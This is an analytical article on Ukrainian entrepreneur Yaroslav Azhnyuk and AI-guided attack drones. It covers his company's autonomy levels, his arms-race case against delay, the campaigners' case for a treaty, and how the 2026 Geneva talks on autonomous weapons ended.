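# Yaroslav Azhnyuk on autonomous weapons: ethics, human control and regulation

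## Who Azhnyuk is and what the company's drones decide

Yaroslav Azhnyuk is a Ukrainian entrepreneur who founded The Fourth Law, a Kyiv company that makes AI guidance for attack drones. He argues publicly that a country under attack must develop autonomous weapons without waiting for the ethical debate about them to finish. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This definition follows the US Department of Defense's policy on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, as set out in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Washington research institute CSIS. States discuss these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, seeks a new treaty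 on them.

Much of the disagreement is about whether a person or software picks the target. With the guidance that Azhnyuk's company sells for use at the front, a pilot picks the target. The company has also been testing drones whose software picks it.

### From pet cameras to weapons

Azhnyuk grew up in Kyiv, studied applied mathematics there, and spent several years in San Francisco building Petcube, whose cameras let people watch and play with their pets remotely. Ukraine's Arms Monitor, a newsletter on Ukrainian military technology, reports that Petcube has shipped more than a million devices. Azhnyuk stepped down as chief executive on the day Russia's full-scale invasion began in February 2022, according to the drone news site DroneXL.

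Before he went into weapons, Azhnyuk lobbied members of the US Congress for arms in 2022 and started a project to connect Ukrainian inventors with investors, the government and the army, he said in an interview with Stone (2025), *In conversation with Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law*. Several groups were trying to do the same, and their efforts merged into Brave1, now the Ukrainian government's defence innovation cluster. He also helped start D3, a fund that invests in Ukrainian defence companies. In late 2023 he founded The Fourth Law, named after an imagined addition to Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, to work on drone autonomy. At about the same time he and his Petcube partners set up Odd Systems, which makes thermal cameras and drones. On 1 December 2026 Azhnyuk announced that the two firms were merging under The Fourth Law's name (Stanislavova, 2026, *The Fourth Law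 and Odd Systems Merge*).

Azhnyuk sells the technology under debate. The merged company supplies cameras and guidance to about 200 drone manufacturers, and it sells finished drones to the Ukrainian state. More than 70 military units use its guidance systems. The company says it cannot make enough to meet demand, and Axon, the American maker of Tasers, bought a stake in it in 2026. In the interview with Stone, Azhnyuk called cheap drone autonomy "the single most important defence technology of this decade" and later looked forward to revenue from exports. His commercial interest doesn't make his argument wrong, and a Ukrainian would have reasons to make it without such an interest. But most of the public figures on how well the products work, and most of the forecasts of what they will do next, come from the company or its customers.

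### Why a drone might need to fly without its pilot

The company's main market is FPV ("first-person view") drones, small drones that a pilot normally flies by live video. They cost around $500 each, carry an explosive charge and usually destroy themselves on impact, although crews also use the same kind of airframe as a bomber or a radio relay. In *The Next War Is Already Here. The West Isn't Ready*, a Latent Space podcast interview recorded on 10 April 2026, Azhnyuk said Ukraine made about four million FPV drones in 2025.

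The pilot sends commands and receives the drone's picture by radio, and Russian jammers can drown out either signal. Terrain can also block the connection. Targets are mostly on the ground, and as the drone descends to hit them, a hill, a wood or the curve of the earth comes between it and the pilot's antenna. The picture then disappears over the last few tens of metres, when the pilot needs it most. Some crews avoid both problems by trailing an optical fibre behind the drone, but the fibre is heavy and shortens the range. Azhnyuk said that its price also rose from about $4 to $32 a kilometre within a few months in early 2026, because builders of AI data centres were buying the same cable.

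Software on board needs no link to the pilot, but how much it must do depends on when the link fails. If contact drops in the last few hundred metres, after the pilot has chosen a target, the drone only has to keep following it. If jamming cuts the link much earlier, before the pilot has seen a target, the software has to find one or the mission fails. The shortage of soldiers is another reason to give the software more to do. CSIS found a broad consensus among Ukrainian commanders that machines should replace people in direct combat, because Russia has far more people it can send to fight. Training a pilot also takes a couple of months, by Azhnyuk's account, so a drone that needs no pilot could be given to almost any soldier.

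### The five levels

Azhnyuk sorts these functions into five levels of autonomy, on the model of the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the software does | Who chooses the target | The company's position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Terminal guidance | Steers the drone over the last few hundred metres | The pilot | In mass production and combat use |
| 2. Bombing | Times the release of a bomb and flies clear | The operator | Launched in 2025 |
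| 3. Target detection and engagement decision | Finds a target and commits to the attack | The software | Reported in testing |
| 4. Navigation | Finds the way without satellite positioning | No change from the level below | Reported in testing |
| 5. Takeoff and landing | Starts and ends the flight | No change from the level below | A stated goal |

Suppose a Russian military truck is parked on a track 30 kilometres from a Ukrainian drone crew. At level one, somebody with a reconnaissance drone has usually already spotted the truck and passed on its position. The pilot flies the whole way there, sees the truck on the screen from about 500 metres, and locks on to it. The software then steers, with or without a radio link. The pilot chose this truck and had the chance to notice if it was, say, an ambulance, but may not be able to change course after locking on. Ukraine's Arms Monitor gives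 the top speed of the company's own FPV drone as 80 kilometres an hour. At that speed, the last 500 metres take a little over 22 seconds, and if the link is down for that time, nobody can call the attack off.

Level two changes little here. The operator marks the truck, the software drops the bomb at the right moment and flies the drone up and away, and the operator takes back control for the flight home.

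The ethical dispute starts at level three, where nobody on the Ukrainian side needs to have seen the truck. The crew sends the drone to an area where a commander expects enemy vehicles, and the software searches for anything that matches the kinds of target its makers or users have specified, then attacks if it finds a match. People have chosen the area, the time and the kind of object, but not the particular object. A launch decision is a decision of this sort, in which people send a weapon into an area and no human later chooses the particular target. If an ambulance is standing on the track, its safety depends on how well the software distinguishes between vehicles, or on whether the commander knew that ambulances used the road.

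The numbering makes this a little harder to see, because it suggests that each level is an equal step. Levels four and five are hard engineering, but they automate flying, and a drone could navigate by itself to a target that a person had picked from a photograph. Added to level three, they let the drone operate farther from any human being. Azhnyuk uses "full autonomy" for a drone with all five levels, which is given an area, flies there, and finds and attacks a target by itself. In the Latent Space interview, he described a soldier who marks on a phone where the drone is and where the enemy is, then waits for the drone to come back. When a host asked whether this meant that no human decided anything, Azhnyuk replied that a person had decided at the beginning.

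Recognising a target is different from choosing one, though reports about "AI drones" often blur the two. The Fourth Law's level-one module already picks out a particular vehicle and follows its outline, as Azhnyuk explained in Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian startup says its drones could work on their own*. Another of its products finds Shaheds, the Iranian-designed drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities, and outlines them in green on the pilot's screen, while the pilot decides whether and how to attack. Neither product commits to an attack on its own. The company's descriptions of level three have varied. Tech.eu's *The Fourth Law secures funding for autonomous defencetech robotics* (2025) lists "target detection and engagement", and Ukraine's Arms Monitor gives "Autonomous Search and Destroy". In April 2026 Azhnyuk included the word "decision", which is the disputed part.

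### What works now and what Azhnyuk has promised

Level one is in wide use. December 2026 accounts of the merger still describe it as the pilot choosing the target and the machine then steering. Компьютерное Обозрение's *The Fourth Law та Odd Systems об'єдналися в єдину компанію* (2026), for example, refers to hits on a target that the operator has selected. The same article reports that the two firms' products are on hundreds of thousands of combat drones, but that total includes cameras, so it doesn't show how many drones have any autonomy. Level two came out in 2025. In the April interview, Azhnyuk also listed target detection and navigation among the systems the company makes, without separating what it sells from what it is developing.

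His forecasts for the rest have been too early. In January 2025 he told Stone that the company would deliver complete autonomy that year, "at least in some limited forms", and that he had said the same to the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz. By July he was more cautious, telling the Kyiv Independent to expect "singular demos" of full autonomy by the end of the year. In April 2026 DroneXL, drawing on a New York Times profile, reported that Odd Systems was testing drones that fly a route by themselves and strike targets that match a stored database, inside a fixed zone they may not leave. That month Azhnyuk told Latent Space that full autonomy was "happening as we speak", but he gave no unit, place or number of drones.

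The January forecast looks wrong, if delivery meant a product that soldiers could use. The July forecast is harder to judge. Tests in April 2026 make a demonstration by December 2025 quite believable, but they don't show when it happened, and a single demonstration was a modest goal. Azhnyuk said in April that at each level the company had found a very wide gap between a prototype and something ready for millions of units. A company representative gave a still longer timeline in correspondence with Ukraine's Arms Monitor, saying that AI would not replace operators within two to three years and might carry out certain standardised missions alone in five to ten.

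Autonomy is further along in air defence. DroneXL reported in April 2026 that the company's interceptor was in final tests of a fully autonomous interception. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* describes another Ukrainian interceptor, Octopus, that is meant to find and destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception. That makes it an autonomous weapon system under the US definition. Interceptors are an easier case than weapons that hunt soldiers and vehicles, because their targets have nobody on board and, as the Cipher Brief points out, waiting for approval during a mass attack could lead to deaths on the ground.

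### The legal terms, and what Ukraine allows

International humanitarian law limits how wars are fought. Its two most relevant duties here are distinction, which means attacking only military targets, and proportionality, which means avoiding civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) argues that both require human judgement, however fast a machine can process data. The pilot who locks on to the truck can make those judgements about that truck. At level three, somebody has to make them beforehand about whatever might be in the area, or leave them to the software. Meaningful human control is the requirement that people know enough about an attack, and have enough influence over it, to be responsible for it, but how much is enough is disputed.

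Ukraine's position on autonomous weapons is less settled than its officials make it sound. CSIS found no definition of an autonomous weapon system in Ukrainian law or policy as of early 2025. At about that time, an interviewee in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* said that no regulation limited military AI, and that the armed forces kept humans involved because they did not yet trust the technology. By August 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, the Defence Ministry prohibited fully autonomous operation and required a human to verify the target in the final stages of interception. Yet the same article finds no official policy or framework for deploying autonomous weapons, so the rule seems to rest on the ministry's statements rather than on legislation.

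UNITED24 Media's version of the rule, which lets software fly the last stage of an attack provided that a person has verified the target, fits Ukraine's drone trials much better than Small Wars Journal's. The journal writes that Ukraine "prohibits the use of AI during the final stage of target interception". Taken literally, that would outlaw terminal guidance, and it cannot be right, because in September 2026 the ministry and Brave1 held trials of this function. *Дрони з ШІ самі знаходять і знищують цілі* (Шподарева, 2026) describes the trials. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving light armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Two hits in three attempts counted as a pass. Six of seven manufacturers passed, and the ministry recommended their systems for purchase while insisting that a human decides to use the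 weapon. Шподарева does not name the seven, so it is unclear whether The Fourth Law was among them.

Practice may be looser. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) reports the ministry's statement that onboard systems take over "navigation and targeting" once a long-range drone reaches its assigned grid square. The rule holds if "targeting" means homing in on an object that a planner has already picked, but if it means finding one, any human verification took place before the drone arrived. Octopus also fits the rule poorly, unless the ministry makes an exception for targets with no crew. Ukrainian soldiers told Radio Europa Liberă for *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026) that people still make the decision to attack, and Kyiv has not confirmed a Ukrainian developer's claim that drones killed Russian soldiers near Bakhmut in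 2024 with no human oversight. But the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), an essay from the law-of-war institute at West Point, calls the requirement of human approval for every lethal attack "effectively dead" because of this war.

As UNITED24 Media reports it, the rule does not restrict levels one and two for Azhnyuk's company but obstructs level three. A unit could not lawfully attack Russian troops with the drones that Odd Systems was testing in April 2026 unless the ministry accepted the choice of an area as verification of whatever the drone finds there.

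## Why Azhnyuk says a country under attack cannot wait

Azhnyuk's public case combines claims about Ukraine's duty to resist, how much a weapons maker has to foresee, and what happens to a state whose enemy gets autonomous weapons first. He moves quickly between these claims in conversation, but they have different premises, so someone could accept one and reject the others.

### The duty to fight back

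Azhnyuk told Latent Space that before founding the company, he had to ask himself whether he was ready to make things that people would use to kill. He had skipped the military training that Ukrainian students normally take, and knew nothing about weapons. He decided to go ahead because of Russia's conduct, citing the terror in places like Bucha, a town near Kyiv where Russian troops murdered civilians in 2022, the abducted children, the raped women, and what he called an intention to destroy the whole nation. He said anyone who thinks about this realises that "it is immoral not to fight back". He also played down the company's part, saying that soldiers do the fighting and his staff are "just passing the ammunition".

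A supporter of a ban on autonomous weapons could agree that Russia's invasion is a grave wrong and that people who can help to stop it have a strong reason to do so. But that leaves open which weapons they may use. The law of armed conflict binds the victim of an invasion as well as the invader, and a Ukrainian chemist who made nerve gas for the front could not justify it by pointing to Bucha. A duty to resist implies a duty to build drones that choose their own targets only if Ukraine cannot resist without them, or can do so only by losing far more Ukrainian lives. Azhnyuk therefore has to show that this is true. Russia's population, about four times Ukraine's, gives the claim some support, but the rest has to come from his arms-race argument.

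### Knives, fire and the wolf

A podcast host agreed that building weapons for one's homeland is easy to defend, but said the technology would spread because Azhnyuk would probably sell it to others. Azhnyuk replied that any technology raises the same question. Surgeons and murderers both use knives, fire can also help or harm, and anyone in North Korea or Russia can use a large language model. He granted that a maker bears "some responsibility" for what people do with a tool. He said the maker can either try to work out every scenario before starting, or make what people need now to save lives and deal with unwanted uses later.

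Azhnyuk said that in a world with a single government and no rivals, officials could calculate all the consequences before they replaced a park with a building. He compared Ukraine to a person facing a wolf in a forest, who deals first with "the wolf that wants to eat you" and afterwards consults Greenpeace, the environmental organisation. The joke makes the serious point that even worthwhile advice has to wait during an attack, because anyone who seeks it first will be killed.

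The knife is the weaker comparison because the person holding it decides on each cut, whereas a drone at level three of Azhnyuk's scale takes over that decision. A good use for a technology also doesn't settle whether armies should have the bad one. Governments banned nerve gas even though the chemistry behind it also gives farmers pesticides.

The wolf is a better comparison, but it persuades largely because the person in the forest has so little time. A wolf attack lasts minutes. Russia's full-scale war has lasted nearly five years, and Azhnyuk's company has worked on autonomy for three of them, which is long enough to fight and consult at the same time. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, does something like this. *Людство втрачає контроль* (Бабич, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he warned that humanity was losing control of military AI and that it was turning autonomous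 drones into a weapon people could hardly control. The comparison also doesn't answer the host's question about sales. Killing a wolf leaves nothing for other people to buy, but the drones will outlast the emergency that justified them, and some of their buyers will not be under attack.

### The arms-race argument

The arms-race argument came up in an exchange about something bigger than a drone. A host asked how soon one AI could take in all the data from a battlefield and choose every target, like a general. Azhnyuk answered that this was technically possible already, though deploying it widely would be harder, and that the most important question was whether "us or our adversaries" would get there faster. If the enemy deployed such a system and became a thousand times faster than you, you would have to catch up. In steps, the argument goes:

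1. Autonomy gives the side that has it a decisive military advantage.
2. The enemy is developing it.
3. A state that falls far enough behind may not survive.
4. People who are dead cannot think about the ethics of war.
5. So thinking about safety is very important, but it "should not slow you down" in developing these systems.

The "thousand times" figure is a supposition, but Azhnyuk applies the same reasoning to drones. He reminded the hosts that "the bad guys" are developing autonomous ones too.

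Ukrainians have a particular reason to take the danger to the state seriously. In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union, the third-largest arsenal in the world, in return for security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. Azhnyuk complains that when Russia attacked, the Americans said they had given assurances, not guarantees. He predicts that many more countries will now work on nuclear weapons. Western states sent Ukraine arms, but the memorandum did not prevent the invasion.

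### How large is the advantage?

Azhnyuk's most concrete figure concerns terminal guidance, where the pilot still picks the target. A soldier with the call sign Grom, whose brigade uses the company's modules, reported that his mission success rate had risen from 20% to 71% and that the zone in which his drones were almost certain to hit had widened from three kilometres to ten. Azhnyuk, who sells the modules, was relaying a customer's report and did not say how many flights it covers. When a host asked what counted as success, he described several kinds of target and many ways to fail but did not give the brigade's definition. An improvement of about three and a half times is still believable, because pilots often lose the picture just before impact. It also falls within the range of two to four times that Ukraine's Arms Monitor reports, citing the manufacturer.

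Azhnyuk estimates that full autonomy makes an FPV drone 10,000 times more capable. He broke that figure down differently for Stone in January 2025 and for Latent Space in April 2026.

| Source of the gain | January 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More people can use a drone | 100 times (from under 10,000 pilots to a million soldiers) | 100 times |
| More missions succeed | 5 to 9 times (from 10% to between 50% and 90%) | 10 times |
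| Each drone flies more missions | 10 times | 10 times |
| Jamming and radio shadow matter less | At least 2 times | Not counted separately |
| Product | 10,000 to 18,000 times | 10,000 times |

The success rates do not support a tenfold rise, which is possible only from a starting rate of 10% or less. Even from exactly 10%, every mission would have to succeed, which Azhnyuk had told Stone was out of reach. A unit that already has Grom's 71% success rate can improve by a factor of 1.4 at most. The January version also seems to count jamming twice, because jamming is already one of the main reasons so few piloted drones hit anything, according to WhoWhatWhy, an American news site whose reporter watched the company's tests.

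The factor of 100 for users is also doubtful, because a million soldiers who can each launch a drone will do 100 times the damage only if they have 100 times as many drones. Azhnyuk said Ukraine's public target for 2026 was seven million drones, or seven a year for each of those soldiers. That is less than double the previous year's output.

Most of the remaining gain does not depend on software choosing the target. Terminal guidance raises the success rate with a pilot still in charge, and level-two bombing is enough to let a drone fly ten missions instead of one. Software that chooses targets can also complete missions in which the link fails early, and it reduces the need for trained pilots. Those gains could be large for a country short of soldiers, but neither version of the estimate shows them separately.

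Sources also disagree about how decisive drones of any kind are. Azhnyuk attributes 70% to 80% of front-line casualties to FPV drones. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, disputes that armed drones are revolutionising war, citing reports that FPVs destroy only 10% to 15% of vehicles and mostly strike armour that mines or missiles have already immobilised. Both could be right, since one figure covers casualties and the other vehicles. Azhnyuk is less enthusiastic about drones than the 10,000 figure suggests. He told Latent Space that brigade and corps commanders had taught him that an operation needs many other things, including tanks, aircraft and logistics.

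### Would falling behind be fatal?

Azhnyuk's claim that Russia is building autonomous weapons too is better supported. In mid-2025 he told the Kyiv Independent that the Russians were about where Ukraine had been a year earlier. *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) summarises New York Times reporting that on 6 July 2026 a Russian drone flown entirely by AI headed for propane tanks at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and killed three civilians. Experts described the system as experimental.

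Ukraine may well have been the first to kill with autonomous weapons. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, dates the first such killings to an unconfirmed attack near Bakhmut in 2024, when a swarm of ten Ukrainian drones killed at least two soldiers. A Russian engineer could therefore have argued that year that Russia had to build these weapons because Ukraine would not wait. The engineer could not have claimed a duty to resist, because Russia was the invader. Without that duty, the arms-race argument gives both sides the same reason to hurry. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that these incentives will "completely push aside human targeting".

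The claim that a state may not survive falling behind is the weakest premise, and some of the evidence against it comes from Azhnyuk. Ukraine survived even though, by his account, Russia was first to use fibre-optic drones on a large scale and Ukraine caught up only around the start of 2026. In April he thought Ukraine led in most categories of drone, while Russia was still ahead in glide bombs and some navigation equipment. He also said Ukraine and Iran had both shown how a less capable country can hold off a stronger one.

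A lead can also disappear quickly. Robert Hamilton, a retired US Army officer and former head of research at the Foreign Policy Research Institute's Eurasia programme, told WhoWhatWhy that Ukraine's Turkish-made Bayraktar drones were effective in 2022 only until Russia learned to shoot them down.

A country that falls behind can survive and still lose thousands of soldiers because of the gap. Azhnyuk would have a more modest and better argument if he based it on those deaths instead of predicting the end of the state.

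### How much delay is too much?

The argument supports "should not slow you down" if the phrase means that engineers should not stop work until diplomats and philosophers agree. It does not show that every safety measure takes too long. Suppose the company needs another month to find out how often its software mistakes an ambulance for a military truck. Ukraine can probably spare a month against an enemy that is a year behind. Some of that work would be necessary anyway for the drones to hit their intended targets. Azhnyuk expects rare and awkward cases to delay autonomous drones much as they delayed self-driving cars.

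His company seems to take the milder view. Some Ukrainian military experts fear that international agreements on AI would restrict Ukraine while Russia carries on. When Ukraine's Arms Monitor put this to The Fourth Law, the company disagreed strongly, calling such agreements "a framework for discipline and trust, not a restriction". It said they raise standards for testing and oversight and make it easier to work with partners. The one agreement the article names, a ministerial statement from a 2024 summit in Seoul, sets out general goals of security, innovation and inclusiveness, so accepting it commits a weapons maker to very little. Azhnyuk appears to have made no public statement on the UN talks or the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and the company's answer does not show whether he would accept a binding treaty.

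### From Ukraine to California

Azhnyuk also urges the United States and Europe to hurry, although they have not been invaded. He told Stone that democracies do future generations a disservice if they innovate more slowly than Russia, Iran and China. He also said, and stressed that he meant it literally, that horrors like Bucha's could reach most of continental Europe within 10 to 15 years.

His main scenario for the United States involves China. In 2025 he asked WhoWhatWhy's readers to imagine 100,000 underwater carriers, each holding hundreds of small drones or perhaps a thousand. By April 2026 he spoke of "maybe tens of thousands" of carriers, which might just be barges and container ships. Their drones, he said, could fly 200 to 300 kilometres inland from any coast, "be it Taiwan or be it California". He also said China could make four billion FPV drones, a thousand times Ukraine's output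 in 2025, in so many simple factories that the United States could not destroy all the factories in a pre-emptive strike.

He offered no calculation for the four billion, and his earlier figure was "a couple of billion" a year. He was describing what China could do, not predicting an attack, and he contrasted China's relations with the United States with Russia's war on Ukraine. He argues that weakness provokes conflict, so a country should arm before it knows who will attack. He has misjudged a threat himself. On the evening of 23 February 2022, a Kyiv taxi driver asked him and his fiancée why they were coming to a city that everyone was leaving. They said that nothing would happen, and the bombing began about eight hours later.

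That is a good reason to prepare early, but it differs from the argument about the wolf. A country at peace has time to decide what its weapons may do before it needs them. The remedies Azhnyuk recommends to Americans, such as more money, faster procurement and closer ties with Ukrainian companies, would not prevent a debate about what those weapons may do. The Chinese scenario also does not call for drones that hunt people. Azhnyuk would answer a mass attack from the sea with a similar mass of cheap interceptors, which would target machines.

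### Atomic energy and grenades

In a July 2025 interview reported in dev.ua's *PetCube CEO Yaroslav Azhnyuk on the importance of AI*, Azhnyuk compared the impact of autonomous weapons and AI-driven information warfare to that of atomic energy, both peaceful and military. He said a fully autonomous drone would be like a grenade that any fighter, Ukrainian or Russian, could carry. He said autonomy might cut the number of drones needed for a hit from ten to two, but the enemy "will be able to do the same". He predicted that within 6 to 12 months, swarms of drones would face swarms of interceptors, and drones over Kyiv or Moscow would hunt moving targets by themselves. The Zaporizhzhia attack came around the end of that period and used a far cruder weapon than the ones he described.

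Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, favours racing to build autonomous weapons. "Autonomous weapons are the new nuclear weapons," he said in an interview carried in Caspian Post's *Enter the Killer Robots*, and countries that have them "will be protected". But nuclear weapons deter because few states have them and a single one can destroy a city. A weapon that every soldier carries is a poor deterrent. Russia and Ukraine each make millions of FPV drones, which haven't stopped either country from fighting.

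The Cold War also offers a precedent for restraint, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms-control treaties while they kept building missiles. Ukraine could likewise support limits on autonomous drones while building them. It is better off with these drones whether or not Russia builds them, and if Russia holds back, Ukraine gains an advantage for as long as its lead lasts. Russia can reason the same way, so both countries end up with the weapon.

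It is hard to say whether Ukraine would prefer that neither side had autonomous drones. Autonomy makes up for a shortage of soldiers, which favours Ukraine. But Azhnyuk also said that in the extreme version of his Chinese scenario, the side with the bigger manufacturing capacity wins, and Russia's economy is many times the size of Ukraine's. A smaller country could therefore have good reason to build these drones now and to want limits on everyone's later, if it could check that the enemy was complying. Checking would be difficult because, as Azhnyuk told WhoWhatWhy, an update can reach drones across the battlefield overnight. A drone that relies on its pilot to choose targets could be choosing them itself the next day.

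## The case for a treaty and its answer to the arms-race argument

Azhnyuk argues that a country should not hold back from autonomous weapons while its enemy goes ahead. Campaigners for a treaty want all countries, including Russia, to hold back together. No campaigner appears to have replied to Azhnyuk by name, and he appears to have said nothing in public about the campaign or the UN talks. This section therefore uses the campaigners' general case for a treaty to answer his argument.

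### What the campaigners would ban

Detailed proposals for a treaty would ban only some autonomous weapons, although slogans about "killer robots" suggest a ban on everything and Human Rights Watch (2024) did call for a treaty "to ban them". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly and those whose behaviour their users cannot predict. Since 2021 it has suggested allowing others only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and only in places without civilians. It would also limit the area, duration and scale of their use, and require supervision by a person who can switch them off.

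Human Rights Watch and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots also combine bans with regulation. They would ban weapons that target people and any system that people cannot meaningfully control. Deen (2026) reports in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked for a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

For the Ukrainian drones described earlier, the ICRC's proposals would work out roughly like this:

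| Weapon | What the ICRC's proposals would do |
|---|---|
| Terminal guidance to a target the pilot has picked | Leave it outside the treaty |
| Interceptor that attacks uncrewed drones by itself | Allow it, with limits |
| Level-three drone that hunts military vehicles | Allow it, with limits |
| Level-three drone that hunts soldiers on foot | Ban it |
| Any autonomous weapon whose user cannot predict its behaviour | Ban it |

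Such a treaty would not restrict the guidance that Azhnyuk's company mass-produces. It would prohibit drones that hunt infantry, and its limits might also rule out some drones that hunt vehicles. A supervisor needs a radio link to switch off a drone, and a main reason for building these drones is that Russia jams the link.

### Why they want it

The moral objection is that software which recognises a human shape and attacks it treats a person as a pattern in data, without anyone having considered whether to kill that person. In an August 2026 appeal for urgent rules, the UN and the Red Cross warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

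Older weapons make this objection harder to state. Landmines also kill without anyone considering the victim, but campaigners can point out that most states have banned anti-personnel mines. Artillery is a harder case for them, because a gunner who shells a trench may know nothing about the people in it, yet few people think that shelling soldiers violates their dignity in some special way. The difference, if there is one, must be that the gunner has decided to attack a particular trench at a particular time. So the objection depends on how specific a human decision has to be.

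The argument about responsibility is more practical, and it gave Stanciuc (2026) its headline, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. Suppose a level-three drone destroys an ambulance. The commander expected only military trucks on that road, the programmers finished their work months earlier, and the manufacturer blames the way the unit used the drone. A war crime normally requires intent or something close to it, so a court might find nobody guilty. The ICRC adds that the weapons can be "unpredictable" in a way that a bullet is not.

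Other reasons for a treaty concern the world outside Ukraine. A 2025 resolution, quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, lists an arms race, miscalculation, escalation, a lower threshold for conflict, and spread to non-state armed groups. Azhnyuk compares an autonomous drone to a grenade that any fighter could carry, which gives some support to the worry about spread.

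### How the Geneva talks ended

The CCW is a general convention to which states add protocols on particular weapons. It has 128 parties, and each protocol binds only those that join it. The parties decide by consensus, so in practice any one of them can block a decision.

Its Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026 and had to decide whether to start negotiating a protocol on autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft within a year. Another proposal set a deadline of 2028. The United States preferred a non-binding text, with a first version by the end of 2029. It argued that states could revise such a text more easily as technology changed, that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomy, properly used, could reduce the danger to civilians. These details come from *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*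 (2026), published by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

Halfway through the week, most of the parties wanted binding rules, according to a count by the campaign Stop Killer Robots in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes what happened next. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the wording the conference adopted is consistent with the account.

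On Friday, delegates were discussing negotiations on a "framework protocol". During the night, supporters of a treaty gave up one phrase after another to win over Russia and the United States. The protocol became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. By about two in the morning, the draft left open whether the instrument would be binding at all, but it kept the instruction to states to "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

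The conference therefore asked its group of experts to write a text by 2028 and to recommend whether it should be binding. KSL's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling this a "significant achievement". The campaign complained of a "watered-down mandate". Nakamitsu's view has some merit, since the experts' previous task was only to list elements a text might contain. But the experts too must agree by consensus, so Russia and the United States can each block a recommendation for binding rules in 2028.

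The list the experts finished in September 2026 shows how far consensus has reached. As 日本時事新聞 summarises it, states should keep autonomous weapons under responsible human command, limit their targets, area and duration, and be able to deactivate them where feasible. States cannot transfer responsibility to a machine. The definition leaves out attacks in which a person decides the specific target and the timing. The ICRC pointed out that the experts had agreed on no prohibitions, and that a ban on unpredictable weapons was dropped from the final text despite wide support.

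### How Russia, the United States and Ukraine lined up

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no single country can block its resolutions, but they cannot compel anyone to negotiate. On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on CCW members to move to negotiations. Russia, the United States, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained, according to 日本時事新聞. The full Assembly had adopted the previous year's resolution by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025).

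Russia and the United States were on the same side in that vote but behaved differently in Geneva. Diplomats accused Russia of filibustering and thought the American delegates were looking for a compromise, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

Ukraine's position is less clear. 日本時事新聞 doesn't say how Ukraine voted in October. Bot Mutiny places Ukraine among the European and NATO states that "expressed support or willingness" for a new protocol (Ukraine is not in NATO). The description is loose, and the same article lists Britain, France and Germany among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. Still, the description suggests that Ukraine was not among the countries blocking a treaty, although it had more reason than most to fear one.

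### The premise that the arms-race argument needs

Even if every step of Azhnyuk's argument is right, it shows only that Ukraine should not stop while Russia continues. A treaty would require both countries to stop. To reject a treaty, Azhnyuk would need the further premise that Russia would refuse to join or would join and cheat.

Ukraine could keep building drones during the negotiations, which need not be long. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties against cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, told the Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months.

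The evidence that Russia would refuse is strong, at least for now. Explaining its vote against a 2023 resolution, Russia told the United Nations that the text was aimed at undermining the expert group in Geneva. But in 2026, when the question was before the Geneva process itself, Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" there either, so the forum does not seem to have been its main objection. There is little evidence that Russia would agree. Its chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations, and instructions can change. Russia also joined the CCW's protocol against blinding lasers, but those lasers mattered much less to its army than drones do.

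If Russia refused to join a treaty, the disadvantage to Ukraine would depend on the kind of treaty, a point missing from the arms-race argument. Under Article 7 of the CCW, countries that have joined a protocol must observe it towards one another, but towards an outsider only if the outsider accepts and applies it. If Ukraine joined a CCW protocol and Russia stayed out, the protocol would not stop Ukraine from using autonomous drones against Russian forces, though the rest of the law of war would still apply.

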